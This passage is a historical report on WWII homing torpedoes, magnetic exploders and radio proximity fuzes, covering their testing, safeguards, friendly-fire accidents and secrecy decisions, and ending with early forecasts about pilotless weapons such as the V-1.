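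The Mark 27, which submarines fired at the escort ships hunting them, needed the opposite rule. A floor switch disabled its homing below a set depth, so that it would not home on the submarine that had fired it. Larger submarine torpedoes also ran straight before they began to search. The Mark 28, for example, followed its gyroscope for the first 1,000 yards, which took it well away from the boat.

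These switches needed no judgement from anyone during an attack, but they worked only where depth or distance separated friend from enemy. A ceiling at 40 feet did not protect a friendly submarine submerged nearby. Allied commanders therefore also barred aircrews from dropping homing torpedoes while working alongside surface ships hunting the same submarine.

### What the tests and the war showed

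Bell Laboratories made 192 test runs in the water between 16 April and 20 October 1942, and Harvard made about as many. Harvard's engineers later dropped production torpedoes from flying boats as well. This was an unusually thorough programme for the time. The Navy spent much of the same period correcting faults in its standard submarine torpedo, the Mark 14. The tests also gave an early warning that a homing torpedo could home on the wrong target. According to another Naval Submarine League article, one prototype chased a distant fishing boat and disappeared, and a fisherman found it on the seabed after the war.

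Test runs can still mislead if the target is too predictable. The Navy's post-war Mark 35 did well against stationary targets and in a few runs against a submarine whose movements everyone knew in advance. Its successor was then tested against a submarine that was free to evade, and NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, reports "depressingly poor" results, although the two versions performed almost identically under the same conditions. In one of these exercises, a torpedo homed quickly and hit something hard, but it was not the target submarine. The review board declared the run invalid, and people involved wondered whether the torpedo had found a foreign submarine spying on the trials. Some torpedoes never started because crews kept overlooking the second of two safety switches, so the designers removed it.

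The Mark 24 went into action in May 1943, 17 months after the Harvard meeting. The Naval Submarine League dates its first sinking to 14 May, when an American flying boat attacked *U-640*. According to a British carrier's history, a Liberator bomber damaged *U-456* with a Mark 24 the day before. Jolie dates the torpedo's first use to July, but May is more likely because two separate accounts agree on that week.

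Jolie's figures for the whole war are more useful. Allied aircraft dropped about 340 Mark 24s, 204 of them at submarines, and sank 37 submarines. The other Naval Submarine League article gives 346 attacks and 68 sinkings, but it appears to have added the American figures to a total that already included them. Subtracting the American figures from Jolie's total gives the results for the other Allies.

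| Who dropped it | Attacks on submarines | Submarines sunk | Share sunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Allied forces | 204 | 37 | 18% |
| American forces | 142 | 31 | 22% |
| Other Allied forces (by subtraction) | 62 | 6 | 10% |

Jolie compares the American 22 per cent with 9.5 per cent for depth charges, drums of explosive that go off at a chosen depth. That comparison somewhat overstates the torpedo's advantage. The figure for all forces is 18 per cent, and crews outside the American forces sank hardly a larger share than crews using depth charges. Jolie credits the Americans' better opportunities for training. With only 62 attacks the gap could partly be luck, but if he is right, much of the benefit depended on the people deciding when and where to drop the torpedo. He also does not say whether the depth-charge attacks took place under similar conditions. Even so, the Navy was pleased with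 the torpedo, and it cut its order from 10,000 to about 4,000 because it needed fewer than it had expected.

About 136 of the torpedoes were not used in attacks on submarines, and Jolie does not explain why. Some were probably dropped on false contacts. That would matter for judging the weapon's safety, because a torpedo dropped where there is no submarine will home on anything else making noise below 40 feet.

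Submarine crews fired 106 Mark 27s and hit with 33, sinking 24 ships. The Mark 28 did worse, with four hits from 14 shots. It arrived late in the war, when there was little time for training. Jolie blames part of the result on a tendency to treat homing as a cure for any aiming error, which would now be called automation bias. The Mark 28 could correct a small error, but only once its hydrophones were within range of the target.

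### The German T5

Germany's T5 torpedo, the Wren (the British called it the Gnat), worked on the same principle. It went into action in September 1943. According to NavWeaps, its designers tuned it to the propeller noise of an escort ship moving at 10 to 18 knots.

The idea of attacking escorts "had not occurred to the Allies" before prisoners mentioned it, according to ibiblio's *Countermeasures to the German Acoustic Torpedo*, a post-war American study. Escorts were small and agile, and they often headed straight for the U-boat, so a straight-running torpedo usually missed them. But their speed made them vulnerable to a homing torpedo, because a faster propeller is louder. A ship at 15 knots could attract a T5 from about five times as far away as the same ship at 7 knots.

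The T5 homed on propeller noise, so it could turn on the U-boat that fired it. Once the torpedo had finished its straight run of 400 metres, German commanders relied more on orders than on technical safeguards to prevent this. The U-boat Archive's *Current Order No. 63 of November 43* (1943) requires the officer of the watch to order a crash dive after firing if the commander is not on the bridge. It also forbids firing at another submarine unless someone has definitely identified it as an enemy. The order gives no reason for the dive, which would also have helped the boat escape an escort, but going deep and quiet was the obvious way to avoid attracting its own torpedo. Historians once suspected that *U-377* and *U-972*, which vanished in the winter of 1943 to 1944, had sunk themselves with T5s. Later research credits British warships with sinking *U-377*, but nobody knows what happened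 to *U-972*.

The Allies protected their ships with noise. They already had a device for sweeping acoustic mines, made of two parallel steel bars that clattered together as a ship towed them. The British version for use against the T5, called Foxer, was about 20 decibels louder than a ship, or ten times the sound pressure. Sound pressure falls roughly in proportion to distance, so the Foxer and the ship were equally loud at a torpedo ten times further from the Foxer than from the ship. If the Foxer was 200 yards astern and the torpedo was directly between the two, the ship became the louder source only when the torpedo was within about 18 yards of its propellers, and so about 182 yards from the Foxer.

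That calculation assumes the torpedo picks up sound equally well from every direction. The Americans made the same assumption at first and towed one noisemaker. The British thought the T5's hydrophones might pick up almost no sound from astern, to keep out the noise of its own propellers. In that case the torpedo could pass over a single noisemaker and pick up the ship ahead. They towed two, side by side and about 100 yards apart, so that when one was behind the torpedo, its hydrophones could still pick up the other.

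Towing Foxer made a ship harder to manoeuvre, and the noise interfered with the ship's own sonar and let U-boats hear it coming from a long way off. The Germans responded with the T11, a torpedo that was less sensitive to Foxer.

Neither side had a good idea of how well the T5 or the noisemakers used against it were working. The Allies mostly learned about a T5 when it hit something, so they had no count of those that a noisemaker had drawn away. German crews, deep underwater, often took the explosions they heard for hits. Uboataces, an enthusiasts' site, says that many of these explosions were premature and that Admiral Dönitz, who commanded the German navy, began to doubt the weapon only in spring 1944. After the first convoy battle with the T5, in September 1943, the Germans claimed to have sunk 12 escorts, but the Allies had lost three.

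### Why hardly anyone objected

Forty-four delegations had debated mines at The Hague. Homing torpedoes left more of the steering to a machine than any earlier naval weapon had, yet they caused almost no public argument.

Homing torpedoes became standard equipment after the war without much protest, even though they were no longer secret. Secrecy is the simplest explanation for the lack of protest during the war, when the Navy even classified the Mark 24 torpedo as a mine so that its name would not reveal what it did.

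The setting mattered more, because an aircrew dropped a Mark 24 after finding what it believed was a submarine, usually in the open Atlantic. If the crew was right about the contact, a noise from deeper than 40 feet was very likely to be a U-boat. The torpedo also ran for only ten minutes and covered about two nautical miles, whereas the drifting mines of 1905 had spent months in shipping lanes full of neutral vessels, and nobody had chosen the ships they sank. A homing torpedo mostly killed the crew that someone had meant to kill. People who objected to submarine warfare were concerned with attacks on merchant ships and passengers, which submarines had been making with straight-running torpedoes since 1914.

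The engineers treated the danger as a design requirement, along with battery life and the shock of hitting the water. The Naval Submarine League's list of what a homing torpedo must have includes safety features to stop it attacking the launching craft or other friendly forces. This approach was practical and led to the ceiling switch, but it narrowed the question to whether the torpedo would hit the wrong vessel and left out whether a machine should be choosing at all. The narrower question was probably the right one for a weapon that somebody had aimed at a particular submarine ten minutes earlier.

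### The torpedo that hit HMS *Biter*

The British escort carrier HMS *Biter* took Mark 24s aboard for her Swordfish biplanes in the autumn of 1943. On 10 November one Swordfish's engine failed, and the crew came down in the sea near a convoy. The impact tore the torpedo loose, and it started up and hit the Norwegian tanker *Gylfe*, which had to turn back to Newfoundland. Six days later another Swordfish, with its torpedo still attached, stalled while trying to land on *Biter* in a heavy swell and fell into the sea beside the ship. Its torpedo also broke free and exploded against *Biter*'s rudder.

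The Royal Navy Research Archive's *A History of HMS BITER* tells both stories. The damage to *Biter* looked slight until she reached the Clyde, where she did not respond to the helm at low speed and nearly hit the liner *Queen Elizabeth*. A diver then found that almost two-thirds of her rudder was missing, and repairs took a month. The Naval Submarine League mentions only that a homing torpedo chased the ship, and some accounts attribute the damage to wreckage from the aircraft. The torpedo is the more likely cause, because a second accident of the same kind happened within a week.

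The ceiling switch should have prevented both accidents. *Biter* drew well under 40 feet of water, so the torpedo must have homed, or at least kept running, above its limit. Neither account explains how. Perhaps the crash damaged the depth control, or the torpedo hit before the control could pull it down. The rule about friendly ships did not help either, because it covered only when crews could drop a torpedo, and nobody had decided to drop these two. Some aircraft return to a carrier still armed, so sooner or later a live torpedo will end up in the water beside it.

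### USS *Scorpion* and the nuclear exception

The American nuclear submarine USS *Scorpion* sank south-west of the Azores in May 1968 with all 99 men on board. The Navy's court of inquiry could not establish the cause with certainty, but it took seriously the theory that one of her own Mark 37 homing torpedoes had destroyed her. In the best-known version, a torpedo started running inside its tube, the crew ejected it, and it then homed on the submarine.

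John Craven, a Navy scientist who helped to find the wreck, supported the torpedo theory. Underwater recordings seemed to show that *Scorpion* had reversed course shortly before she sank. Crews were trained to do this if a torpedo started running in its tube, because a 180-degree turn was supposed to make a Mark 37 shut itself down. But later examination of the wreck found no clear sign of a torpedo hit from outside, and several analysts think that gas from the main battery exploded. The recordings can be interpreted in more than one way, and a submarine could turn round for many reasons. The official cause is still unknown, so *Scorpion* should not appear in a list of homing accidents.

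*Scorpion* also carried two Mark 45 torpedoes with nuclear warheads. According to NavWeaps, the Mark 45 had no homing system and would not explode on hitting a target or passing close to one. The crew used a wire both to steer it accurately and to detonate it. The Navy let a torpedo with 330 pounds of ordinary explosive home on a submarine by itself, but when the warhead was nuclear, it kept people in control of both steering and detonation.

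### CAPTOR, a mine that fires a torpedo

CAPTOR combined the homing torpedo with the naval mine, the weapon that the Hague delegates had argued over. Its capsule, moored far below the surface, held a Mark 46 torpedo. When its sonar picked up sounds that matched a submarine's, the capsule opened and the torpedo swam out to search for the source.

The Mark 46 could send out pulses of sound and steer by the echoes. This let it find a quiet submarine but also introduced new errors, because the seabed, the surface and sea life return echoes too. The Naval Submarine League's *U.S. Navy’s First Active Acoustic Homing Torpedoes* describes one remedy, used in the Mark 37, which ignored echoes from anything moving towards or away from the torpedo at less than about 1.2 knots. This removed many false alarms, but it also meant missing submarines that were barely moving.

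The Mark 24 had been acceptable mainly because, in 1943, a person had found a submarine, or thought so, a few minutes before the torpedo began to search. CAPTOR removed that step. The crew laying the mine chose a patch of ocean and left, and the mine then had to detect a submarine and start the attack by itself, perhaps months later. A submarine's nationality could not reliably be identified from sound alone. The 1907 rule that a torpedo must become harmless after missing would apply only after the attack, not while the mine waited. Keeping friendly submarines out of the area reduced the risk to the minelayer's own side, but a neutral submarine would have had only whatever warning the minelayer chose to give.

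### The verdicts on homing torpedoes

Aube's forecast was roughly right about the battleship's fate but wrong about the timing and the means. The battleship lasted another sixty years, and aircraft did more to end it than torpedo boats did, though the aircraft often carried torpedoes, as at Pearl Harbor. This report does not score the charge that the weapon was underhand, or the similar charges against mines.

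The fear that a torpedo would circle back on the vessel that fired it was justified. The *Huáscar*'s crew had seen the danger in 1879, yet 65 years later *Tang* still sank much as anyone who knew that story would have predicted. A known fault that rarely occurs is easy to leave for later, particularly when most of the crews who could report it are dead.

The fear that the Mark 24 homing torpedo would attack its own side was justified, but it focused on the wrong situation. The engineers had prepared for a torpedo that a crew dropped on purpose, whereas crashing aircraft released the ones that harmed the *Gylfe* and, almost certainly, *Biter*. This judgment is provisional, since someone at Harvard or in the Royal Navy may have raised the danger of a crash beforehand.

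The question remains open for the T5. No U-boat has been proved to have sunk itself with one, but German precautions may have prevented such losses, and a boat that sank itself in mid-Atlantic would have left no witnesses. CAPTOR can't be judged either, because it was never used in war.

Crews' excessive faith in the Mark 28 can provisionally be classed as an unvoiced failure. It did less harm than the other failures and caused only some missed shots in the last months of the war, but no ceiling or floor switch could have prevented it.

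## Magnetic exploders and radio proximity fuzes

During the Second World War the US Navy's Bureau of Ordnance, which supplied the fleet's weapons, issued two new influence fuzes. The Mark 6 exploder was meant to set off a torpedo beneath a ship's hull, and the radio proximity fuze to burst an anti-aircraft shell close to an aircraft. A person still aimed each weapon, and the fuze determined only when it exploded. Both fuzes relied on vacuum tubes, the fragile glass valves used in radio sets of the time. Their results differed, and much of the difference came from testing. The Mark 6 worked so badly that the Pacific Fleet's commander ordered crews to disconnect its magnetic trigger, whereas the proximity fuze became one of the most successful weapons of the war.

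### How the Mark 6 sensed a hull

By the 1920s navies were protecting the sides of large warships with armour and hollow outer compartments. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, an explosion a few feet under the keel could still break such a ship in two, so one torpedo might sink it. In June 1922 the Bureau told its torpedo station at Newport, Rhode Island, to develop an exploder that would set off a torpedo beneath the keel.

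*Torpedoes*, a chapter of the Bureau's official history (Rowland and Boyd 1953), describes the resulting exploder, the Mark 6, which worked on the same principle as a magnetic mine. As the torpedo neared a steel hull, the change in the earth's magnetic field produced a small voltage in the exploder's coils, and vacuum tubes amplified this voltage enough to release a firing pin. The Mark 6 also had a contact trigger, in which a hard knock dislodged a weight and released the same pin. The flow of water armed the charge, as it did in *Tang*'s torpedoes, and in the Mark 6 this took about 450 yards.

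The earth's magnetic field dips steeply at Newport and is almost horizontal near the equator, so the same ship distorts it differently in the two places. Newport did most of its testing at one magnetic latitude. An exploder that worked well there could fire too early, or not at all, in the South Pacific.

### Two live shots before the war

In May 1926 Newport fired two torpedoes with the new exploder at an old submarine, *L-8*. One passed under her without exploding and the other sank her, according to the Naval Submarine League's *A New Perspective*. The Navy did not repeat the test before the war. One success in two shots is hardly evidence, since it is statistically compatible with any true success rate between about 1 and 99 per cent.

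One reason for stopping was that a torpedo cost about $10,000, and the Navy wanted its practice torpedoes back. The Council of American Ambassadors' *The Great Torpedo Scandal* describes how crews set them to pass beneath the target ship and fitted them with water-filled heads, which emptied at the end of the run so that the torpedoes floated. These exercises tested neither the warhead nor the exploder.

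The other reason was secrecy. The Bureau feared that foreign navies would redesign their hulls or find a countermeasure if they learned of the Mark 6. It therefore gave the fleet a dummy version without the magnetic trigger, and until the summer of 1941 it told hardly anyone that the real one existed. Britain, Germany and Italy had meanwhile built their own magnetic exploders.

Some people noticed problems. In 1938, destroyer crews practising off California saw torpedoes surface with mud on their heads in 90 feet of water, which meant the torpedoes had run far too deep. The Bureau's investigator blamed poor maintenance or rough handling. In 1939, after the Newport station reported unexplained early explosions, a visiting physicist spent about a week studying the Mark 6, found four causes and told the Bureau that the station's engineers were not testing it properly. The Bureau ordered corrections,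 but they were not enough.

The depth fault persisted because of a subtler error in testing. Newport checked how deep a torpedo ran with a recorder that measured water pressure, but the recorder was placed where the flow around the torpedo altered the pressure. The torpedo's own depth control was also badly placed and erred in the same way, so the recorder's readings made the depth look correct. When torpedoes occasionally went through test nets at the wrong depth, Newport trusted the recorder and discounted the nets.

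### What submarine crews found

After Pearl Harbor, captains began reporting torpedoes that passed under ships without exploding. In June 1942 Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded American submarines in Western Australia, had his crews fire at a fishing net without asking the Bureau's permission, which the Naval Submarine League calls a risk to his career. The torpedoes were running 10 to 11 feet deeper than set. The Bureau had also advised crews to aim ten feet below the keel. As a result, many torpedoes had passed some 20 feet below it, often too far away for the magnetic trigger to respond.

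The Bureau admitted the depth error on 1 August 1942. Once crews allowed for it, torpedoes began exploding up to 50 feet short of the hull. Submariners thought this happened to about 10 per cent of their shots, and the Bureau thought 2 per cent at most. An early explosion looks much like a hit through a periscope, so neither figure is reliable. According to NavWeaps, many captains left port with the magnetic trigger switched on, as ordered, and switched it off once out of sight of land.

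On 24 July 1943 Admiral Chester Nimitz, the Pacific Fleet's commander, ordered his submarines and destroyers to disconnect their torpedoes' magnetic exploders. That same day USS *Tinosa* crippled a huge Japanese tanker, then hit her repeatedly with torpedoes that failed to explode. *Tinosa*'s captain kept his last torpedo for inspection. Tests at Pearl Harbor and in Chesapeake Bay showed that a square hit, which should have been the best kind, pressed so hard on the firing pin that friction stopped it. Staff at the Newport torpedo station had noticed the friction in the late 1930s and fitted a stronger spring, but the Navy then made its torpedoes faster, so they struck harder. A lighter pin and a stronger spring fixed the fault that autumn, about 21 months after the United States entered the war.

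For much of that time, submariners felt that the Bureau blamed them. Some captains joked that it defined a dud as "a skipper's alibi to explain his miss". The Bureau had some reason for doubt, because some captains reported hits with more than 60 per cent of their torpedoes and others, using the same equipment, with fewer than 10 per cent. In mid-1943 a report from the submariners' own command at Pearl Harbor counted only nine contact failures in more than 1,800 shots, which was badly wrong. The Bureau's chief, Admiral William Blandy, eventually rebuked both Newport and his own staff, and ordered that no torpedo device become standard until they had tested it in conditions close to battle.

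Germany had run into much the same problem in 1940. During the invasion of Norway that April, U-boats attacked British warships and transports repeatedly and sank almost nothing, because their torpedoes ran too deep and the magnetic triggers fired early or not at all. The contact trigger was little better when the torpedo struck at a shallow angle. The Naval Submarine League notes that Admiral Dönitz, who then commanded the U-boats, called the testing methods "criminal". A court martial convicted senior officers of the torpedo inspectorate. The Germans went back to contact triggers within months.

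### How the proximity fuze worked

Anti-aircraft gunners mostly used time fuzes, which someone had to set before firing so that the shell would burst when it was expected to reach the aircraft. A small error in the estimated distance made the shell burst too far away to do harm. In August 1940 the Bureau asked the National Defense Research Committee, the civilian body that later backed the Mark 24 homing torpedo, for a fuze that would sense the aircraft itself. Physicist Merle Tuve led the work, and in 1942 his group became Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory. British scientists contributed a circuit design.

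The fuze was a radio transmitter and receiver about the size of a pint milk bottle, in the nose of the shell. It sent out a continuous wave, and a nearby aircraft reflected some of it. Because the shell was closing on the aircraft, the reflected waves arrived slightly more often than the transmitter sent them out. This is the Doppler effect, which also raises the pitch of an approaching train. The two waves combined in the circuit to give a slow "beat" at the difference between their frequencies. Hinman and Brunetti (1946), in *Radio Proximity Fuze Design*, who worked on the versions for bombs and rockets, give the formula:

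beat frequency = (2v / λ) × cos θ

Here v is the speed of the projectile relative to the target, λ is the wavelength, and θ is the angle between the projectile's path and a line to the target. If a rocket flies at 450 metres a second relative to its target and the wavelength is 3 metres, the beat frequency is 300 hertz while the target is almost straight ahead. The frequency then drops, reaching zero as the rocket draws level with the target.

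Designers used this drop to time the burst. A shell's fragments fly mostly sideways, carried a little forward by the shell's motion, so the shell should burst just before it passes the aircraft, when θ is about 60 to 75 degrees. By then, the beat for the same rocket would have fallen to between 150 and 80 hertz. An amplifier tuned to that range gave its strongest output at the right moment and filtered out most other signals. When the output crossed a set threshold, usually within about 70 feet of the target, a gas-filled tube called a thyratron switched on and let a stored electrical charge flow into a small detonator, which set off the shell.

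Hinman and Brunetti likened this to intelligence, by which they meant changing a course of action to suit the circumstances. But the fuze responded the same way to anything that reflected radio waves strongly enough, including the sea, the ground and friendly aircraft.

### Keeping it from firing near the gun

A fuze that explodes near metal is dangerous on a ship. Johns Hopkins APL's *APL and the VT Fuze* ("VT" was a deliberately uninformative code name) describes the main safeguard, a switch less than half an inch long. Mercury in its inner chamber shorted the firing circuit. When the gun fired, the shell's spin forced the mercury out through a porous wall, which delayed arming by 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. A shell from the Navy's 5-inch gun travels roughly 260 to 430 yards in that time.

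The battery was a safeguard too. Its acid sat in a glass capsule that broke only with the shock of firing, so a fuze in storage had no power. Many versions also had a device that destroyed the shell after it passed the target, to protect friendly forces beyond it and keep the enemy from recovering an intact dud.

The laboratory's limit was one burst at the muzzle in a million rounds, but for ordinary reliability the Bureau accepted a success rate of only 50 per cent. The two standards are consistent because a burst at the muzzle could kill the gunners, while a dud wasted one shell out of many and left them no worse off than a badly set time fuze would have. A failed torpedo was a far more serious loss, because the submarine's crew had risked their lives to get into position and might not get a second chance.

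### From a "pipe dream" to USS *Helena*

Many scientists thought the fuze was impossible to build. It had to withstand about 20,000 times the force of gravity when the shell was fired, then spin with the shell nearly 500 times a second. A member of Tuve's group later recalled, in a history from Johns Hopkins APL, that most people considered the idea a "pipe dream" and a waste of time. Tuve's staff dropped hearing-aid tubes onto concrete, spun them in centrifuges and shot them out of guns, then strengthened whatever had broken. They fired shells almost straight up so that they could recover them and examine the damage.

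In a test over water on 29 January 1942, 52 per cent of a batch of proximity fuzes from a trial production line worked at the end of a five-mile flight. *VT Fuzes*, by Rowland and Boyd, reports that a later factory batch reached 70 per cent. On 12 August the cruiser USS *Cleveland* fired at radio-controlled aircraft over Chesapeake Bay in a trial planned to last two days. Howeth, who was on board, writes in *The Proximity Fuze* (1963) that four bursts destroyed all three available targets early on the first day, although their controllers were making them dodge.

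Testing continued after production began, and at first the Navy flew a tenth of each day's output back across the country for test firing. The team working on fuzes for bombs, rockets and mortars, at what is now the National Institute of Standards and Technology, dropped 15,000 bombs and fired nearly 24,000 rockets and about 3,000 mortar shells, according to NIST's *Radio Proximity Fuzes*. By comparison, the Mark 24 torpedo had several hundred test runs.

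USS *Helena* fired the first successful proximity shells in combat on 5 January 1943, off Guadalcanal. Four Japanese dive-bombers had just attacked its task force. One pilot, probably thinking he was out of range, flew straight and level as he left, and *Helena*'s second salvo brought him down.

Navy ships fired 36,370 5-inch anti-aircraft shells that year. A quarter had proximity fuzes, and the Navy credited them with 51 per cent of the aircraft shot down. By that count, a shell with a proximity fuze was about three times as likely to bring down an aircraft as one with a time fuze. Gunners may have saved the new shells for the best targets, and it must have been hard to tell whose burst had hit an aircraft, but the gap is too large for either to fully explain it.

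### Why the Allies kept it over the sea

General Henry "Hap" Arnold, head of the US Army Air Forces, had advised against developing the fuze at all, according to *Deadly Accuracy* in Invention & Technology. He and other air generals feared that the enemy would jam it or, worse, recover one and copy it. A copy would have endangered the thousands of Allied bombers due to fly over German anti-aircraft guns, which still used time fuzes. The Combined Chiefs of Staff, the senior British and American commanders, therefore banned the fuze wherever the enemy might recover a dud, which in practice limited its use to over water. Allen's history of the fuze recounts that when a dud landed on Sicily in 1943, headquarters sent a patrol to fetch it.

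The ban also ruled out shelling enemy-held coasts, but crews may not always have obeyed it. NavWeaps reports that two American destroyers fired proximity shells at Japanese positions on Tarawa in November 1943, but Rowland and Boyd write that ships used the fuze only over water for its first two years. If the Tarawa account is right, the breach did little harm to the secret, since American troops captured the island within days.

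### The jammer

Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, did not believe Tuve's assurance that nobody could interfere with the fuze. He and the physicist Alfred Loomis asked Winfield Salisbury, an engineer at Harvard, to try. In *Proximity Fuse Jamming*, Salisbury recalls building a transmitter whose signal varied at about the beat frequency of an approaching target. The fuze could not distinguish this signal from a real reflection.

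At Tuve's test range, falling shells normally burst 30 to 40 feet above the ground. With the jammer on, they burst at about 4,000 feet. Tuve blamed a bad batch, much as the Bureau had blamed torpedo crews. When Salisbury switched the jammer off, the shells burst at the normal height again.

Salisbury wrote, well after the event, that Bush and Loomis had told him not to tell the armed forces that the fuze could be jammed, because they thought commanders would refuse to use it. His is the only account of this episode. The decision was risky, and it resembled the Bureau's decision to keep the Mark 6 from the people who would use it. But the scientists at least knew what the fuze's weakness was and had a working jammer to study.

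### The V-1 and the Ardennes

In June 1944 Germany began launching pilotless V-1 flying bombs at London, and the Combined Chiefs made an exception to the ban. In July the defenders moved about 500 heavy guns to the Channel coast, where duds would fall into the sea. Over the last month of the main attack, the share of engaged V-1s that the defenders destroyed rose from 24 per cent in the first week to 79 per cent in the last. On the final day of large-scale attacks, only four of 104 bombs reached London.

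The fuze was one of several improvements, and no one has separated their effects. The new gun positions kept gunners out of the way of friendly fighters, and crews gained practice with each raid. Francis (1945), in *Shells hunt targets by radio*, partly credits an electronic predictor that calculated where to aim.

The Combined Chiefs approved use over land on 25 October 1944, at first mainly to defend Antwerp against V-1s. Field artillery still needed General Eisenhower's permission when Germany attacked in the Ardennes on 16 December. Near Monschau that morning, an American artillery commander, Colonel Axelson, used the shells without it to help a hard-pressed cavalry unit, and the German attack there collapsed. Eisenhower asked for clearance three days later, and by 21 December all restrictions had gone. (One American veteran, Ross, in *Proximity fuse use prior to the Bulge*, believes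 he saw the shells in use near the German border some weeks earlier.)

Shells that burst about 30 feet up sent fragments down into foxholes. According to Francis, German prisoners muttered that the weapon ought to be outlawed. General George Patton wrote that his guns had caught a battalion crossing the Sauer River and killed 702 men "by actual count". He thought armies would need "some new method of warfare" once they all had the shell.

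### The captured shells and the stolen fuze

The Germans captured proximity shells in the same battle. Salisbury puts the number at 20,000 and describes a rush to build 200 of his jammers, presumably in case the Germans fired the shells back. Francis writes that the Germans overran a dump holding thousands and that American troops retook it intact. Neither thinks the Germans realised what they had. Their own engineers had worked on radio fuzes for years and given up, and Salisbury believed the engineers had told the army such a shell was impossible.

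Some German commanders realized that the Americans had something new, and Allen cites an intelligence report that they offered a reward for an intact fuze. The soldiers who overran the dump may not have heard about it yet. Invention & Technology reports that the Germans collected fragments but could not piece them together before the war ended.

The Soviet Union got the fuze from a spy. Around Christmas 1944 Julius Rosenberg, an engineer who inspected radio equipment for the US Army, gave a complete one to his Soviet contact, Alexander Feklisov, in New York. Feklisov described the handover in his memoirs. The patrols and the ban on using the fuze over land could not have stopped Rosenberg, because he had access to the factory. The United States executed him in 1953 for conspiracy to commit espionage, in a case mainly about atomic secrets.

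### Bursts near friendly ships

A proximity shell that missed its aircraft could explode near another ship in the same formation. The Navy recognised this danger. The Bureau of Ordnance's *VT Fuzes for Projectiles and Spin-Stabilized Rockets* (1946) explains that omitting the usual second fuze in the base made shells at the end of their flight less dangerous to surface craft. Later fuzes also had a circuit to stop reflections from waves setting them off. Neither Howeth nor Rowland and Boyd describe a proximity shell damaging a friendly ship.

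Shells with proximity fuzes may have hit friendly forces. On 9 January 1945 stray gunfire hit the battleship USS *Colorado* in Lingayen Gulf, in the Philippines, and killed 18 of her crew. The Navy's short history of the ship does not identify the fuze. Dozens of ships were firing at low-flying aircraft, so tracing a fragment to a particular kind of shell would have been difficult. Army instructors also warned that artillery shells with these fuzes endangered American spotter aircraft flying near their path, but left no count of any losses.

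### Whether the secrecy was worth the delay

By 1944 the US Army had proximity shells for most of its guns. The ban kept them out of Italy, Normandy and most of the autumn fighting on Germany's border. Nobody knows how many Allied soldiers died because of it, but the shells' effect in the Ardennes suggests the number was considerable. The ban did much less harm at sea, because shells fired at aircraft there mostly fell into the water.

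The benefit depended on how quickly Germany could have copied the fuze from a dud. The Americans had taken more than two years to get from the first request to mass production, with about 3 per cent of the country's physicists on the project. Five companies tried to mass-produce the tubes, and only one made enough of them to the required quality. A dud would have saved the Germans a lot of time in the laboratory but much less in the factory, and by 1944 Allied aircraft were bombing their factories heavily. The Germans could have built a jammer much faster than a copy of the fuze.

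The ban was sensible in 1943, when Germany still had time to copy the fuze and use it against bombers. By the summer of 1944 the case for it was weak, and the Chiefs probably waited several months too long to lift it, though they did not know that the war in Europe would end the following May.

### The verdicts on the two fuzes

The Mark 6 did explode early, as feared. The physicist had identified the problem in 1939, and the destroyer crews had found the depth fault a year before that. The depth recorder had the same error as the torpedo, which counts provisionally as a failure that no one had warned about. The Bureau also feared foreign countermeasures, but Rowland and Boyd could not establish whether Japan had adapted its ships to defeat the exploder. Rival navies had built their own magnetic exploders, so the secrecy mainly kept American sailors from finding the faults.

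The scientists who called the proximity fuze impossible were wrong, and German engineers made the same mistake with worse consequences. According to NIST, the armed services at first thought the bomb and rocket versions unsafe and unreliable. Many early fuzes did fail, but the fear of dangerous early bursts was largely unfounded. By 1946 the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance ranked its shell fuzes as perhaps its safest to handle and fire. The Bureau was judging its own product, as it had with the Mark 6, but this time it had experience with millions of rounds.

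The fear of jamming also counts as unfounded during the war, because no enemy is known to have jammed the fuzes. But Salisbury had shown that jamming was technically possible, and in the mid-1950s the US Army was testing a truck-mounted jammer against artillery proximity shells.

We can't tell whether Arnold's fear that Germany would copy a dud was justified before December 1944, because the ban may have prevented it. In the five months after that, the armies used the fuze widely over land and no German copy appeared. The wider fear of losing the secret was directed at the wrong place, because the fuze was stolen for the Soviet Union from a factory in New York.

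Patton's forecast did not come true. Other armies acquired the shell, and soldiers responded by roofing their trenches, spreading out and riding in armoured vehicles, all of which they had done before. Invention & Technology reports that by the 1991 Gulf War about 56 per cent of artillery rounds fired had proximity fuzes. Howeth thought the atomic bomb had made the forecast obsolete within a year, though he noted that the bomb relied on a proximity fuze to explode at the right height.

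## Forecasts about robot weapons and automatic machines, 1944 to 1983

The V-1 flying bombs started a public argument in the summer of 1944, because anyone in London could hear them coming. Earlier critics had mostly discussed one weapon at a time, but over the next forty years generals, ministers, mathematicians and psychologists made forecasts about automatic machines in general.

Some of these forecasts had only an error of date, meaning that the machine did roughly what the forecaster had expected, but decades earlier or later. An error of kind is a mistake about what the machine would do or which human job it would replace, and more time does not correct it.

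### The "unnatural" flying bomb

The V-1 was a small, pilotless jet aircraft. According to Time's *Things That Go Bump*, a gyrocompass control box kept it on a steady course. A little propeller on the nose measured the distance flown, and after a set number of turns the bomb dived. The V-1 sensed its heading and the distance it had flown, but it could not sense its target, which people had chosen before the launch.

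Orwell (1944), in *As I Please*, his column for the British weekly Tribune, mocked the widespread complaint that pilotless planes "seem so unnatural" for implying that a bomb dropped by a live airman was natural. He also objected to some journalists calling the V-1 barbarous and indiscriminate after two years of British bombing of Germany. He thought people denounce every new weapon until their own side adopts it, as they had with the crossbow, gunpowder, the machine gun and the submarine. Newberry had made a similar point about mines in 1906.

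Orwell was right about the V-1. American engineers copied it within months, and the US forces ordered it in large numbers, though the war ended before they used it. But he was wrong about poison gas, which was also on his list. The main armies of the First World War all used it, yet their governments still signed a ban on its use in 1925.

The complaint is hard to define. In *The Robot War*, the military commentator Strategicus (1944) compared the V-1 and the later V-2 rocket to a howitzer, which also fires from a distance at a target its crew cannot see. A writer in The Spectator (1944) thought the Germans could fairly argue that flying bombs followed the same principles as the Luftwaffe's raids. Both were right about delegation, because the V-1 automated the flying but people still chose London as the target. A bomber's crew could in theory look down and turn back, but crews who bombed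 cities at night seldom did.

### Aircraft without crews and missiles between continents

General Arnold had opposed the proximity fuze, but he was bolder about aircraft. Whiteman Air Force Base's *Evolution of airpower* quotes his 1945 prediction that aircraft "with no men in them at all" might fight the next war. He advised his listeners to throw away everything they had learned about aviation in war. He had some reason to expect rapid change, since the V-1, the V-2 and the first jet fighters had entered combat within a few months of each other.

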